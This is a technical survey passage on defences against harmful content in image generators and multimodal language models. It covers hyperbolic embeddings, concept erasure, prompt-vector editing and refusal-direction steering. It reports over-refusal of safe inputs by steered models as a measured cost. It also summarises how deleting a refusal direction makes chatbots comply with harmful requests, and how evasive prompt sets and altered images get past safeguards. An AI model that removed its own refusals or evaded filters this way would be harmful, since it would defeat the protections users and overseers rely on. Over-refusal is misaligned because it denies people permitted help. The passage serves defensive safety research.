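Distance works better for text, at least on familiar data. Maljkovic and colleagues' radius-based detector, applied to the output of HySAC's text encoder, reached an F1 score of 0.98 on ViSU. The same kind of detector scored 0.66 on ordinary CLIP, about what flagging every prompt would achieve.

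However, the HySAC version caught only 66% of 340 sexual and violent prompts from I2P. It correctly passed 99% of captions from COCO, though ViSU's safe captions also come from COCO.

Because the harm is still visible in the vector, a second tool can trace it to particular words. Maljkovic and colleagues estimated how much each word pushed a prompt outward, then deleted or replaced those that pushed it furthest. Deleting them brought 85% of flagged prompts back inside the safe region. Replacing them with an antonym or a language model's suggestion brought back 65%, but kept more of the original meaning.

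### How much the curvature contributes

Poppi and colleagues also trained a flat version of HySAC with the same settings. In that version, unsafe text retrieved the matching safe image 2.1% of the time, and unsafe images never retrieved the matching safe text. This suggests that curvature matters, but the flat version was also much worse with safe queries (32.8% against HySAC's 49.8%), so settings chosen for hyperbolic space may have suited it badly.

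*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) gives further reason for doubt. It examined seven released models from three hyperbolic families, including MERU. In all seven, the points lay so close to the origin that the space was almost flat, with distances distorted by at most 2.2%. The cones were at or near their maximum width, so specific items could satisfy the penalty even if the model had not learned a hierarchy. Training can reach this state by lowering the curvature, which widens every cone. Kim and colleagues add that their tests could have missed weaker forms of order.

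HySAC was not one of the seven, but its cut-off of 0.53 suggests that it may work in a similar regime. At its starting curvature, κ = 1, the distortion at that distance is about 5%. At κ = 0.1, the lowest value that training allows, the distortion is about 0.5%, and every cone at that distance has its maximum half-angle of 90°. This would help explain the sensitivity to cone width, because a limit of 90° still forces the more specific item outward, but multiplying it by 1.25 gives 112.5°, which no longer forces the item outward. HySAC's four peaks are evidence of order, but vectors in flat space can also be sorted by length.

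Luo and colleagues identify a conflict between the two kinds of training term. If a general item and a specific one lie at distances $\rho_p$ and $\rho_q$ from the origin, with an angle θ between them, then for κ = 1 their Lorentz distance d satisfies

$$\cosh d=\cosh(\rho_q-\rho_p)+\sinh\rho_p\,\sinh\rho_q\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Even when the directions match exactly (θ = 0), the contrastive terms still push the gap $\rho_q-\rho_p$ towards zero, and HySAC uses that gap to mark harm. This may be why such small changes in the cut-off matter so much.

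Their alternative, AURORA, matches images and texts by angle alone and leaves distance free to represent the hierarchy. It had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 ordinary classification datasets. Luo and colleagues did not apply it to harmful content, but the same change would be natural to try in HySAC.

### Is harmful content more specific?

The premise behind the ordering comes largely from how ViSU was made. Its unsafe captions were made by rewriting safe ones, so they often describe the same scene with something added. In one pair printed by Maljkovic and colleagues, the safe caption describes a tiled bathroom, and the unsafe one adds blood and an assault. The premise holds here because the unsafe caption still describes a bathroom.

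The assumption that harmful content is a more specific kind of safe content doesn't hold for the ViSU pair that turns a snowboarder into a robber, because robbery is not a kind of snowboarding. It also fails for some short prompts. "Violence" is a more general idea than "two dogs asleep on a red sofa", so a hierarchy of specificity would put it nearer the origin, where HySAC is meant to place safe content. Distance from the origin in HySAC may therefore partly measure how much detail was added when safe captions were rewritten as harmful ones. Comparing short harmful prompts with long harmless ones would test this.

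ViSU's mislabelled harmless pictures add another source of error, because HySAC learns from them to place some ordinary scenes far from the origin.

### Who can use the mark

Marking harmful content makes it easier to find, which helps moderators but would equally help someone looking for abusive material. HySAC retrieved the right unsafe image for 81.4% of unsafe texts, compared with 73.1% for CLIP. Some of this gain probably comes from training on ViSU rather than from the marking.

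Poppi and colleagues said they would release HySAC with code that cannot move queries towards unsafe content. This is a weak safeguard for a public model, because the move is simple arithmetic on a vector. A company that runs the encoder on its own servers can control access by reserving unsafe retrieval for moderators and recording each use.

Redirection needs no such controls, but a HySAC vector gives no protection until another component acts on its distance. Poppi and colleagues also expect that Stable Diffusion's image network would have to be adapted before it could use the inward move.

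The choice between marking harmful content and unlearning it is separate from the choice of geometry. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) removes concepts from MERU, a hyperbolic model. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) marks harmful content without hyperbolic space. It describes cones in the hidden states of a text-only language model and classifies a state as unsafe if it falls inside any of them. Several cones can cover harms that have little in common.

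*MMAligner* (2026) trains multimodal language models to place unsafe requests that include pictures inside the refusal region that already exists for text. The training heavily penalises hidden states that fall outside the region. A state inside the region receives a penalty of δ², where δ is its distance from the boundary, because pushing states too far in could make the model's answers unreadable. The training therefore gathers unsafe requests just inside the boundary, whereas HySAC's cone penalties set no outer limit.

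## Removing harmful components when an image is generated

The operator of an image generator can also remove the harmful part of a prompt's vectors before the image network uses them, without retraining or otherwise changing the text encoder. Covering a new harm may only require adding a few words to a list. But the vectors also hold everything else the prompt describes, and the image network can still draw something harmful from vectors that appear to contain nothing harmful.

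### Subtracting a direction

The basic operation is projection, which subtracts a vector's component along a concept direction. If v is the direction and has length 1, then

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

In the two-dimensional example from the section on finding directions, v was (−0.707, 0.707) and the unsafe item at (0.5, 0.866) scored 0.26. Subtracting 0.26 times v moves the item to about (0.683, 0.683), where its score is 0. The formula for deleting a subspace whose directions are the columns of U is $x'=x-UU^{\top}x$.

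Projection changes harmless items too. A photograph of surgery at (0.65, 0.76) shares some of the harmful component, so it scores 0.08 and moves to about (0.705, 0.705). A typical safe item at (0.8, 0.6) scores −0.14 and moves to (0.7, 0.7), which is closer to the harmful side. Subtracting only positive components, with max(0, x · v) in place of x · v, would leave the safe item unchanged but still change the surgery photograph.

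### What LEACE guarantees

If v is the difference of means, projection makes the harmful and harmless groups have the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is exactly the condition under which linear classifiers become useless, and gives the method that achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. The formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, LEACE removes at most one direction. The formula then simplifies to

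$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{+}\delta}\,\delta$$

where δ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the vectors vary and $\Sigma^{+}$ is its (pseudo)inverse. The fraction measures how much of the concept is present, using the direction of a probe that corrects for other variation, while the edit itself runs along the difference of means.

The earlier example shows the benefit. Its first entry records blood plus red light, and its second records red light alone. Suppose half the pictures contain blood, regardless of lighting. A bloody picture at (4, 3) and a bloodless one at (3, 3) have the same lighting. LEACE estimates blood by subtracting the second entry from the first, replaces that estimate with its average of 0.5, and so moves both pictures to (3.5, 3). Ordinary projection along (1, 0) would move both to (0, 3), which also hides the blood but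 changes the vectors far more. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two methods are equivalent when the data average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions.

After LEACE, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including those that logistic probes and support vector machines minimise. The guarantee applies only to the distribution of data used to compute the edit, so it doesn't cover a new kind of harm.

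The guarantee also applies only to loss, not to accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still partly rank items when the group averages are equal. Suppose four harmless items all score 0 and four harmful ones score 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off of 0.5 labels seven of the eight items correctly. Training with a convex loss would not find this cut-off, because the item at −3 would add too much to the loss.

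Nonlinear classifiers can do even better. In the meme example with the crowd and the tumbleweed, the mean memes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave every vector unchanged. A nonlinear classifier could then identify every mean meme by multiplying the two entries, since the product is 1 for mean memes and −1 for harmless ones.

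Even a linear system can regain some of the behaviour that erasure was meant to prevent if it is retrained on the edited vectors. *LEACE* tested the method by removing gender from short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model. Classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained this classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

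### Is nonlinear erasure impossible?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, offer a proof that perfect erasure must destroy useful information when a concept is encoded nonlinearly. They consider any function r that makes the edited vector r(X) fully independent of the concept Z. The vectors must have finite variance and must carry some information about Z. The theorem states that every such function, unless it is constant, changes the vectors more than replacing them all with their average does:

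$$\mathbb{E}\|r(X)-X\|^2>\mathbb{E}\|X-\mathbb{E}[X]\|^2$$

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a vector has two independent entries, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and only the first records harm. Setting the first entry to 0 removes all information about harm and changes each vector by a squared distance of 1. Replacing every vector with the average, (0, 0), changes each by 2. The proof wrongly treats r(X) as constant within each category. Independence only requires r(X) to have the same distribution in every category, so r(X) can still vary with the harmless parts of X. The theorem also assumes nothing about curved surfaces, so if it were true it would rule out easy cases like this one.

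The practical worry behind the theorem is still reasonable. In plots of language models' hidden states, Yang and colleagues saw a curved boundary between harmless prompts and ones designed to get round refusals. *LEACE* conjectures, more cautiously, that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could store the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it. Nobody has shown that CLIP's vectors store harm in a form that is this hard to find.

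### Vectors, weights and pictures

A safeguard can remove a concept from a prompt's text vectors, from the generator's weights or from the finished picture. Removing it from the text vectors doesn't ensure that it will be absent from the picture. The image network is highly nonlinear and uses the token vectors at every step, so it may respond to traces of the concept that a linear test misses. The text encoder also spreads meaning across tokens, so editing only the vector for a harmful word can leave some of the word's meaning in the other vectors.

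Sometimes the harm comes from the image network's weights rather than the text. Tan and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a woman in a Renaissance style, which may produce a nude because many Renaissance paintings show nudes. Editing the weights can also fail, because the network can often still produce the same picture from words that the edit didn't cover.

### One subspace for every prompt

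SAFREE (Yoon et al., 2024) embeds a list of unsafe keywords, treats the subspace spanned by their embeddings as toxic, and projects the prompt's token vectors away from it. It also weakens some frequencies in the partly generated image.

Removing harmful components during generation works well on nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) reports that it reduced the share of I2P pictures with nudity from 17.8% to 1.45%, while FID on everyday COCO captions worsened from 16.7 to 19.3. Park and colleagues tested a wider range of harms, using prompts for the 20 ViSU categories, and found a smaller reduction, from 32.0% to 20.5%. One would expect this if the categories share few directions.

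SAFREE also transferred poorly to FLUX.1, a newer generator. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards, FLUX.1 produced nudity 73.4% of the time without protection and 72.2% with SAFREE. The similarity between the pictures and the harmless versions of the prompts fell from 0.311 to 0.261, so SAFREE made the pictures worse while barely reducing nudity.

### Directions for each category

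Tan and colleagues' method, DTVI, edits both the text vectors and the image network of Stable Diffusion v1.5. For the text, they train a support vector machine to tell seven categories of unsafe prompt apart. They combine the boundaries around each category into one direction $w_c$, then subtract the prompt's components along all seven:

$$X'=X-\sum_{c}(Xw_c)\,w_c^{\top}$$

The rows of X are the prompt's token vectors. Because the classifier compares harms only with each other, these directions leave out whatever all harms have in common. To cover this shared part, DTVI makes a second edit that subtracts the average difference between unsafe prompts and safe counterparts, such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". The two edits together may change the prompt's vectors by at most 10% of their overall length.

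For the image network, Tan and colleagues compute another difference of means, this time from the outputs of the cross-attention layers at each step. They use pairs in which the unsafe prompt is the safe one with a harmful word added at the end. If h is such an output and $v_c$ is the direction for category c, the correction is

$$h'=h-\sum_c\max(0,\;2\,h\cdot v_c)\,v_c$$

The factor of 2 removes the harmful component and also pushes the picture towards the safe side. With a single direction, for example, a component of 0.3 becomes −0.3.

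On four sets of sexual prompts, DTVI removed an average of 94.4% of the unsafe pictures that the unprotected model produced. The average over the seven I2P categories was 88.6%, ranging from 77.8% for harassment to 100% for hate. It did worse on violent prompts designed to evade safeguards, removing 62.4%.

Tan and colleagues also tested each half alone on three of the sexual sets. FID here measures how much the pictures generated from harmless COCO captions differ from those of the unprotected model.

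| Part of DTVI in use | Unsafe pictures removed | FID on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| Text vectors only | 54.2% | 19.3 |
| Image network only | 77.6% | 12.7 |
| Both | 93.0% | 20.5 |

The text edit was the less effective of the two and changed harmless pictures more. The 10% limit may have limited its effect, since a higher limit removed more unsafe pictures but also raised FID. The table still shows how much harmful content can get through after the text is edited.

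DTVI applies all its corrections to every prompt. SafeRedir, which first decides whether a prompt is unsafe, removed 89.2% of unsafe pictures in the same comparison, slightly fewer than DTVI, but had an FID of only 4.4. Tan and colleagues defend correcting every prompt by arguing that a selective method gives no protection when it fails to recognise an unsafe one.

### Sparse features

Kim and Ghadiyaram look for finer directions with a sparse autoencoder. They trained one on token vectors from the tenth of the twelve layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder. It has 3,072 features, of which at most 32 are active for any token. To remove nudity, they encode a short list of nudity-related words as features and subtract the corresponding directions from the prompt:

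$$x'=x-0.5\,D\,z_{\text{nudity}}$$

Here $z_{\text{nudity}}$ holds the feature strengths for the list of words and D is the autoencoder's decoder. The features come from the list, so for each concept the method subtracts the same vector from every prompt, including harmless ones, despite its finer dictionary.

That shift cut the rate of nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 0.36%. A slightly stronger shift cut the average rate over four sets of evasive prompts from 87.1% to 4.3%. On COCO captions, FID rose from 16.7 to 18.7 and CLIPScore fell from 31.3 to 30.8. The method added 0.14 seconds to the three seconds each image took. In a comparison of 50 pairs of safe images, 22 people preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

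The I2P result is probably too favourable, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts. They also compared layers, dictionary sizes and steering strengths by their results on I2P. The four evasive sets are a better test, since the autoencoder was not trained on them.

### Editing the weights

Weight edits change the network once instead of changing each prompt. A common target is the set of matrices in the cross-attention layers that convert token vectors into a form the image network can use. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces such a matrix $W_0$ with the W that minimises

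$$\sum_{i\in\text{erase}}\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\|^2+\sum_{j\in\text{keep}}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2$$

The first sum pushes the network to treat each unwanted concept $c_i$ like a substitute $c_i^{*}$, and the second pushes it to treat the other concepts as before. An exact formula gives the best W, so the edit takes seconds. But this W is a compromise between the two sums, and a concept meant to be kept can change a good deal if it resembles an erased one.

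Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, remove this compromise. They can first choose the substitute by projecting the unwanted concept onto a subspace of safe concepts. They then allow only edits that have no effect on the listed concepts. For one erased concept c, let $c_\perp$ be the part of c at right angles to everything on the "keep" list. The edit is then

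$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(c^{*}-c)\,c_\perp^{\top}}{\|c_\perp\|^2}$$

Multiplying this by a listed concept gives 0, because $c_\perp$ is at right angles to it. Multiplying it by c gives $W_0(c^{*}-c)$, which is the change needed.

This protection can make the edit disrupt unlisted concepts more, especially when a listed concept closely resembles the harmful one. Suppose "surgery", at (1, 0), is on the list, and the edit erases "stabbing", at (0.8, 0.6). Then $c_\perp$ is (0, 0.6), and an unlisted concept at (0, 1) changes 1.67 times as much as "stabbing" does. If "stabbing" were closer to "surgery", at (0.96, 0.28), the factor would be 3.6.

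Zhang and colleagues tested the method on objects and artists' styles, so its effect on harmful pictures is unknown. For ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.8% of pictures, down from 85.9%. Accuracy on the other nine kinds fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, the classifier recognised the erased object in 7.8% of pictures, and accuracy on the other kinds fell by 6.7 points. On FLUX, it recognised the erased object in 1.0% of pictures with the new method and 23.9% with UCE.

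Listed concepts still changed slightly in Stable Diffusion because the vector the matrices receive for a concept always depends on the word's position and the rest of the prompt as well. Changing the weights can also fail to remove a concept from the pictures. UCE left golf balls recognisable in 56% of pictures because its code changed only the last word of the phrase, and the network still drew golf balls when "ball" had the meaning of "sphere".

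Measurements of how well UCE removes harmful pictures vary widely. On MMA-Diffusion, another set of evasive prompts, Tan and colleagues found that it removed 16% of unsafe pictures, Park and colleagues found 57%, and Kim and Ghadiyaram found 82%. Tan and colleagues erased seven harms at once and scored the pictures with a multimodal language model, while the other two teams used a nudity detector. These differences probably explain part of the gap, and they make it unwise to compare percentages from different papers.

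Weight edits may also make some pictures less safe. Tan and colleagues counted 12% more unsafe pictures on I2P's sexual prompts with ESD, which removes concepts by fine-tuning, than with no defence. They hand-checked 68 ESD pictures from cases where the defence seemed to have backfired, and judged 45 unsafe. Some of the effect is therefore real, but about a third of the automatic verdicts they checked were wrong.

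### CALM: moving each prompt to its own safe side

Different harms share few directions in the embedding space, so Park and colleagues designed CALM to move only the harmful tokens in a prompt, and only as far as necessary.

The method starts from 210 matched pairs of unsafe and safe terms, 30 for each I2P category. ChatGPT wrote them, and nobody selected or corrected them by hand. Many of the safe terms are harmless activities related to the unsafe ones, such as "following up" for "stalking" and "bookkeeping" for "fraud". Others rely on a second meaning of the unsafe term, such as "photography" for "shooting". "Politics" is a looser match for "terrorism", because the two differ in much more than harmfulness.

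When a prompt arrives, CALM compares it with both halves of every pair. If x is the prompt's vector, and $u_i$ and $b_i$ are those of the unsafe and safe terms, the margin is

$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i)$$

A positive margin means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the n margins in each category into a score that gives more weight to the larger ones:

$$s_c=0.1\,\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}e^{m_i/0.1}\Bigr)$$

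CALM selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt unchanged. One close match is not always enough for a category to be selected. For example, if one of 30 margins is 0.20 and the others are all −0.05, the score is about −0.02 and CALM ignores the category.

For each selected category, CALM uses the difference of means over the matched pairs, scaled to length 1, as a direction q. A token h needs correction if $q\cdot h+0.05\|h\|$ is above 0. With a single category, the nearest acceptable point is

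$$h'=h-\bigl(q\cdot h+0.05\|h\|\bigr)\,q$$

If q is the direction from the two-dimensional example, the unsafe item at (0.5, 0.866) moves to about (0.718, 0.648), slightly to the safe side of the midpoint where projection put it. The safe item at (0.8, 0.6) stays where it is. The surgery photograph at (0.65, 0.76) would still move if the earlier step selected the category. When a token is on the unsafe side for several categories, CALM finds the nearest point that is on the safe side for all of them.

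CALM makes another correction while the picture forms. At each step, the generator estimates the noise in the unfinished picture once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two, r, pushes the picture towards the prompt. CALM also makes estimates for the unsafe and safe terms of each selected category. The difference between those, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $g_c$ at every point of the picture. CALM then adds to r

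$$\Delta r=-3\sum_c w_c\,\max(0,\;g_c\cdot r)\,g_c$$

where the weights $w_c$ favour the categories with the highest scores. It does this only in the first 30% of the steps, which have the most influence on the overall layout, and never makes the correction longer than r itself.

Park and colleagues compared CALM with other methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using three sets of prompts designed to produce nudity despite safeguards, the third of which is UnlearnDiffAtk. The percentages are the shares of pictures in which a detector found nudity, and FID is for 10,000 harmless COCO images.

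| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 24.5 |
| UCE | 11.4% | 26.5% | 41.4% | 25.3 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 28.4% | 60.3% | 26.4 |
| CALM | 7.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 24.7 |

CALM had the lowest rates of these methods, and its FID was almost the same as the unprotected model's. Similarity between COCO pictures and their captions fell only from 0.312 to 0.309. Each picture took 7.7 seconds to generate instead of 5.5.

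In a smaller test with 30 prompts at a time, deleting one pooled subspace left nudity in 45.6% of pictures, compared with 6.7% for the full method. Omitting either the text correction or the correction during image formation made the results worse. Letting CALM select all seven categories didn't raise the rate of nudity, but the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. Selecting categories therefore seems to help mainly by protecting the rest of the prompt.

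CALM also reduced other harms, though by less. On 379 I2P prompts, the average rate of harmful content across the seven categories, as judged by a multimodal language model, fell from 37.8% to 15.9%. Over the 20 ViSU categories, the rate fell from 32.0% to 11.5%. Safe-CLIP did better on ViSU, at 9.0%, but it was trained on that dataset, and the difference is only five pictures out of 200 per method.

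There is less evidence on safety-adjacent prompts, although protecting them was a main reason for CALM's design. In the text encoder's space, CALM's approach preserved harmless terms and their neighbours better than a global subspace did. For generated images, Park and colleagues show selected examples, and their overall scores for harmless prompts come from everyday COCO captions. Counting how often CALM alters requested images of boxing matches or surgery would test this protection more directly.

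The choice of pairs also matters somewhat. When Gemini and Qwen generated new pairs from the same instructions, the nudity rates on Ring-A-Bell were 3.8% and 1.0%, respectively, compared with 7.6% for ChatGPT's pairs. On MMA-Diffusion, the rates for the three sets ranged from 12.2% to 21.3%. All three sets beat the other methods in the table on every test, so the approach doesn't depend on one particular set of pairs.

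To use CALM with another generator, Park and colleagues embed the same pairs with that generator's own text encoder. On Ring-A-Bell, nudity fell from 69.6% to 24.1% for SDXL, from 39.2% to 16.5% for SANA 1.5 and from 62.0% to 19.0% for OmniGen2. FLUX.1 had the smallest proportional drop, from 73.4% to 43.0%, and the similarity of its pictures to the harmless versions of the prompts also fell, from 0.311 to 0.286.

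## Steering multimodal language models toward refusal

An image generator with a safeguard can only respond to a harmful prompt by drawing something else, whereas a chatbot can decline in words. Most chatbots have learned to decline harmful written requests, but they do so much less reliably when the harm comes from a picture. Further safety training would require large collections of harmful pictures, which are harder to gather than harmful sentences and distressing to label. Several teams have therefore tried to strengthen the models' existing tendency to refuse by changing the models' hidden states while they run.

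### The refusal direction

The usual starting point is a difference of means between requests that a model refused and requests that it accepted:

$$r=\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

The averages use hidden states at the last input token, just before the model generates the first word of its reply. Steering adds a multiple of the vector $r$ to a hidden state $h$, giving $h'=h+\alpha r$.

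Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, the first representing its tendency to refuse and the second representing the topic. The model starts its reply with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and its score for "Sorry" exceeds its score for "Sure" by twice the first coordinate. At (−1, 3) the difference is −2, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 12%. Adding (2, 0) moves the state to (1, 3) and raises the probability to 88%. The topic coordinate stays the same, so the refusal can still mention the right subject. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so a reply that starts with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

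Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that adding such a vector made text-only chatbots refuse harmless instructions. Deleting the vector's direction from every layer made them comply with harmful requests they normally refused.

Researchers use the name "refusal direction" for the results of several different comparisons. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average activation for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones, regardless of how the model replied. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so whether prompts are sorted by harmfulness or by the model's reply, the resulting direction may reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

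### From text to pictures

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, investigated whether a refusal direction computed from text alone would also work for pictures and videos. They started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions, and kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted. If d is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, their first version of steering was

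$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

With α = 1, this doubles the state's component along d, which moves the state further towards refusal if the component is positive and further towards acceptance if it is negative.

Three models were steered with a direction from text while being asked to describe pictures from ViSU. At most layers, steering made them refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the direction carried over to pictures to some extent. But steering at one layer of Gemma 3 also made it refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures.

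The cause was a modality gap inside the language model. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe pictures had a large positive component along d, so doubling that component pushed both toward refusal. The unsteered model refused only 0.1% of the safe pictures, so a component that goes with refusal in text does not necessarily lead to refusal when the input is a picture.

The shift isn't always in the same direction. Zou and colleagues, who developed ShiftDC, found that adding pictures made LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 represent requests as safer. Measuring the shift in each model is therefore better than assuming its direction.

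D'Incà and colleagues' full method, MARS, measures the shift using pictures filled with random colours, which show nothing safe or unsafe. It subtracts their average state from that of each new input:

$$h_c=h-\mu_{\text{neutral}}$$

MARS, Liu and colleagues' method of re-centring with neutral images, works on the same principle as ShiftDC. It needs no captions, unlike ShiftDC, but it assumes the shift is about the same for every picture. Eight coloured pictures gave nearly the same results as 128.

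After re-centring, safe pictures mostly had negative components along d and unsafe ones positive components. MARS changes only inputs for which $h_c\cdot d$ is positive. It moves them along d by the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, which are also re-centred:

$$h'=h+\rho\,d,\qquad \rho=\min\bigl(\|h_c-\mu_{\text{accepted}}\|,\;\|h_c-\mu_{\text{refused}}\|\bigr)$$

This limit is meant to keep the state within the region that the text examples cover, because larger moves can make a model's output incoherent.

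Suppose d is (1, 0) and the accepted and refused averages lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). An input at (0.5, 1) is 2.7 from the accepted average and 1.8 from the refused one, so it moves by 1.8 to (2.3, 1). An input at (0.1, 1) moves by 2.1 to about the same place, while one at (−0.1, 1) doesn't move. MARS therefore behaves like a classifier with a cut-off at $h_c\cdot d = 0$, and a harmless input that barely crosses the cut-off gets a full push towards refusal. A push that grew with $h_c\cdot d$ would move borderline inputs less.

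MARS makes this change in a single layer, at every position of the input and at the first token of the reply. To choose the layer without any harmful pictures, it gives each layer three scores based on text:

- how closely the refusal direction matches one computed from a second set of instructions
- how accurately the nearer average predicts whether an instruction from the second set is safe
- how far safe instructions lie on the safe side of the midpoint between the averages

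It rescales each score to a 0-to-1 range across the layers and picks the layer with the highest total. Steering every layer worked much worse than steering one. InternVL3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%, and Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe pictures.

### What MARS gained and what it cost

The table shows how often five models refused to describe ViSU's pictures, and their accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. Results before the arrow are without MARS, and those after it are with MARS.

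| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused, MARS without re-centring | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 4.0% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 99.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 63.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.8% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
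| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 5.3% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Re-centring made the biggest difference in Molmo2, which otherwise refused nearly everything. In Qwen3-VL, it prevented most of the mistaken refusals but also lowered the refusal rate for unsafe pictures by 19 percentage points, from 97.9%.

Even so, if 1% of pictures were unsafe, only about 26% of Qwen3-VL's refusals under MARS and about 6% of InternVL3.5's would be correct.

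Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU, which D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. The same model refused only 0.6% of safe ViSU pictures, so testing on everyday photographs did not reveal the problem. The over-refusal on MMMU may occur because plain coloured pictures are a poor baseline for diagrams with long exam questions, which would then fall on the harmful side of the cut-off.

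It isn't clear that a model should refuse requests about all of ViSU's unsafe pictures. The request was only to describe them, and a moderator or a blind user might have good reason to ask for that. When people checked 1,000 similar generated pictures for ShieldCLIP, they judged only 73.2% unsafe.

D'Incà and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". By this measure, InternVL3.5 with MARS refused 88.3% of requests on HADES, but a separate safety classifier rated only 79.8% of its replies safe. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

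The direction from text also raised refusal rates on unsafe videos paired with innocent-looking questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5. LLaVA-1.5, which has weak safety training, refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, but a direction computed from those 33 still raised its refusal rate by 28 percentage points on unsafe ViSU pictures and by 32 on HADES.

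A rival method, SASA, trains a classifier on multimodal safety data and triggers a refusal when the classifier detects harm. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe pictures, but also 71.1% of safe ones. Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of unsafe pictures. Training on harmful pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a better boundary between safe and unsafe inputs than one based on text.

### Steering away from harmful answers

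The opposite approach is to find a direction that leads to harmful answers and subtract it. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) did this with ASTRA in *Steering Away from Harm*. They used 16 images that had been adversarially altered to make a model comply with harmful requests. They estimated which image tokens contributed most to compliance, then subtracted the model's hidden state with those tokens masked from its hidden state with them present. The average difference is the direction v.

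Always subtracting v would also disturb harmless conversations, so ASTRA uses

$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(h-h_0,\,v)\bigr)\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $h_0$ is an average state over many ordinary inputs. As in MARS, re-centring comes first and only inputs on the harmful side change. But here the push grows with the cosine, so a borderline input changes only a little.

When Qwen2-VL was given altered images, ASTRA reduced its rate of harmful answers from 67–76% to 5–18%, depending on how strongly the images were altered. Without re-centring, the rate was 25–73%. Ordinary performance barely changed (Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 49.1 to 48.7), and each token took about 2% longer to generate.

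The direction transferred unevenly to other kinds of input. When the harmful request appeared as writing in a picture, steering reduced the rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 6.3% in LLaVA-1.5, but only from 38.8% to 33.8% in Qwen2-VL. The direction was built from altered images, so it may partly represent the alterations, which are absent when the request is written in a picture.

Wang and colleagues also tried refusal vectors computed from text, which left 22–53% of Qwen2-VL's answers harmful. They attribute this to a mismatch between text and images. The results for MARS suggest that re-centring can correct much of this mismatch, although the two papers tested different models and different kinds of harm.

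### Thousands of concepts

DACO uses a large dictionary of concepts instead of one direction for refusal or compliance. To build it, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, took 15,661 concepts from the lexical database WordNet and used CLIP to find captioned pictures for each. They ranked the pictures by

$$\sqrt{-\ln s_{\text{image}}-\ln s_{\text{caption}}}$$

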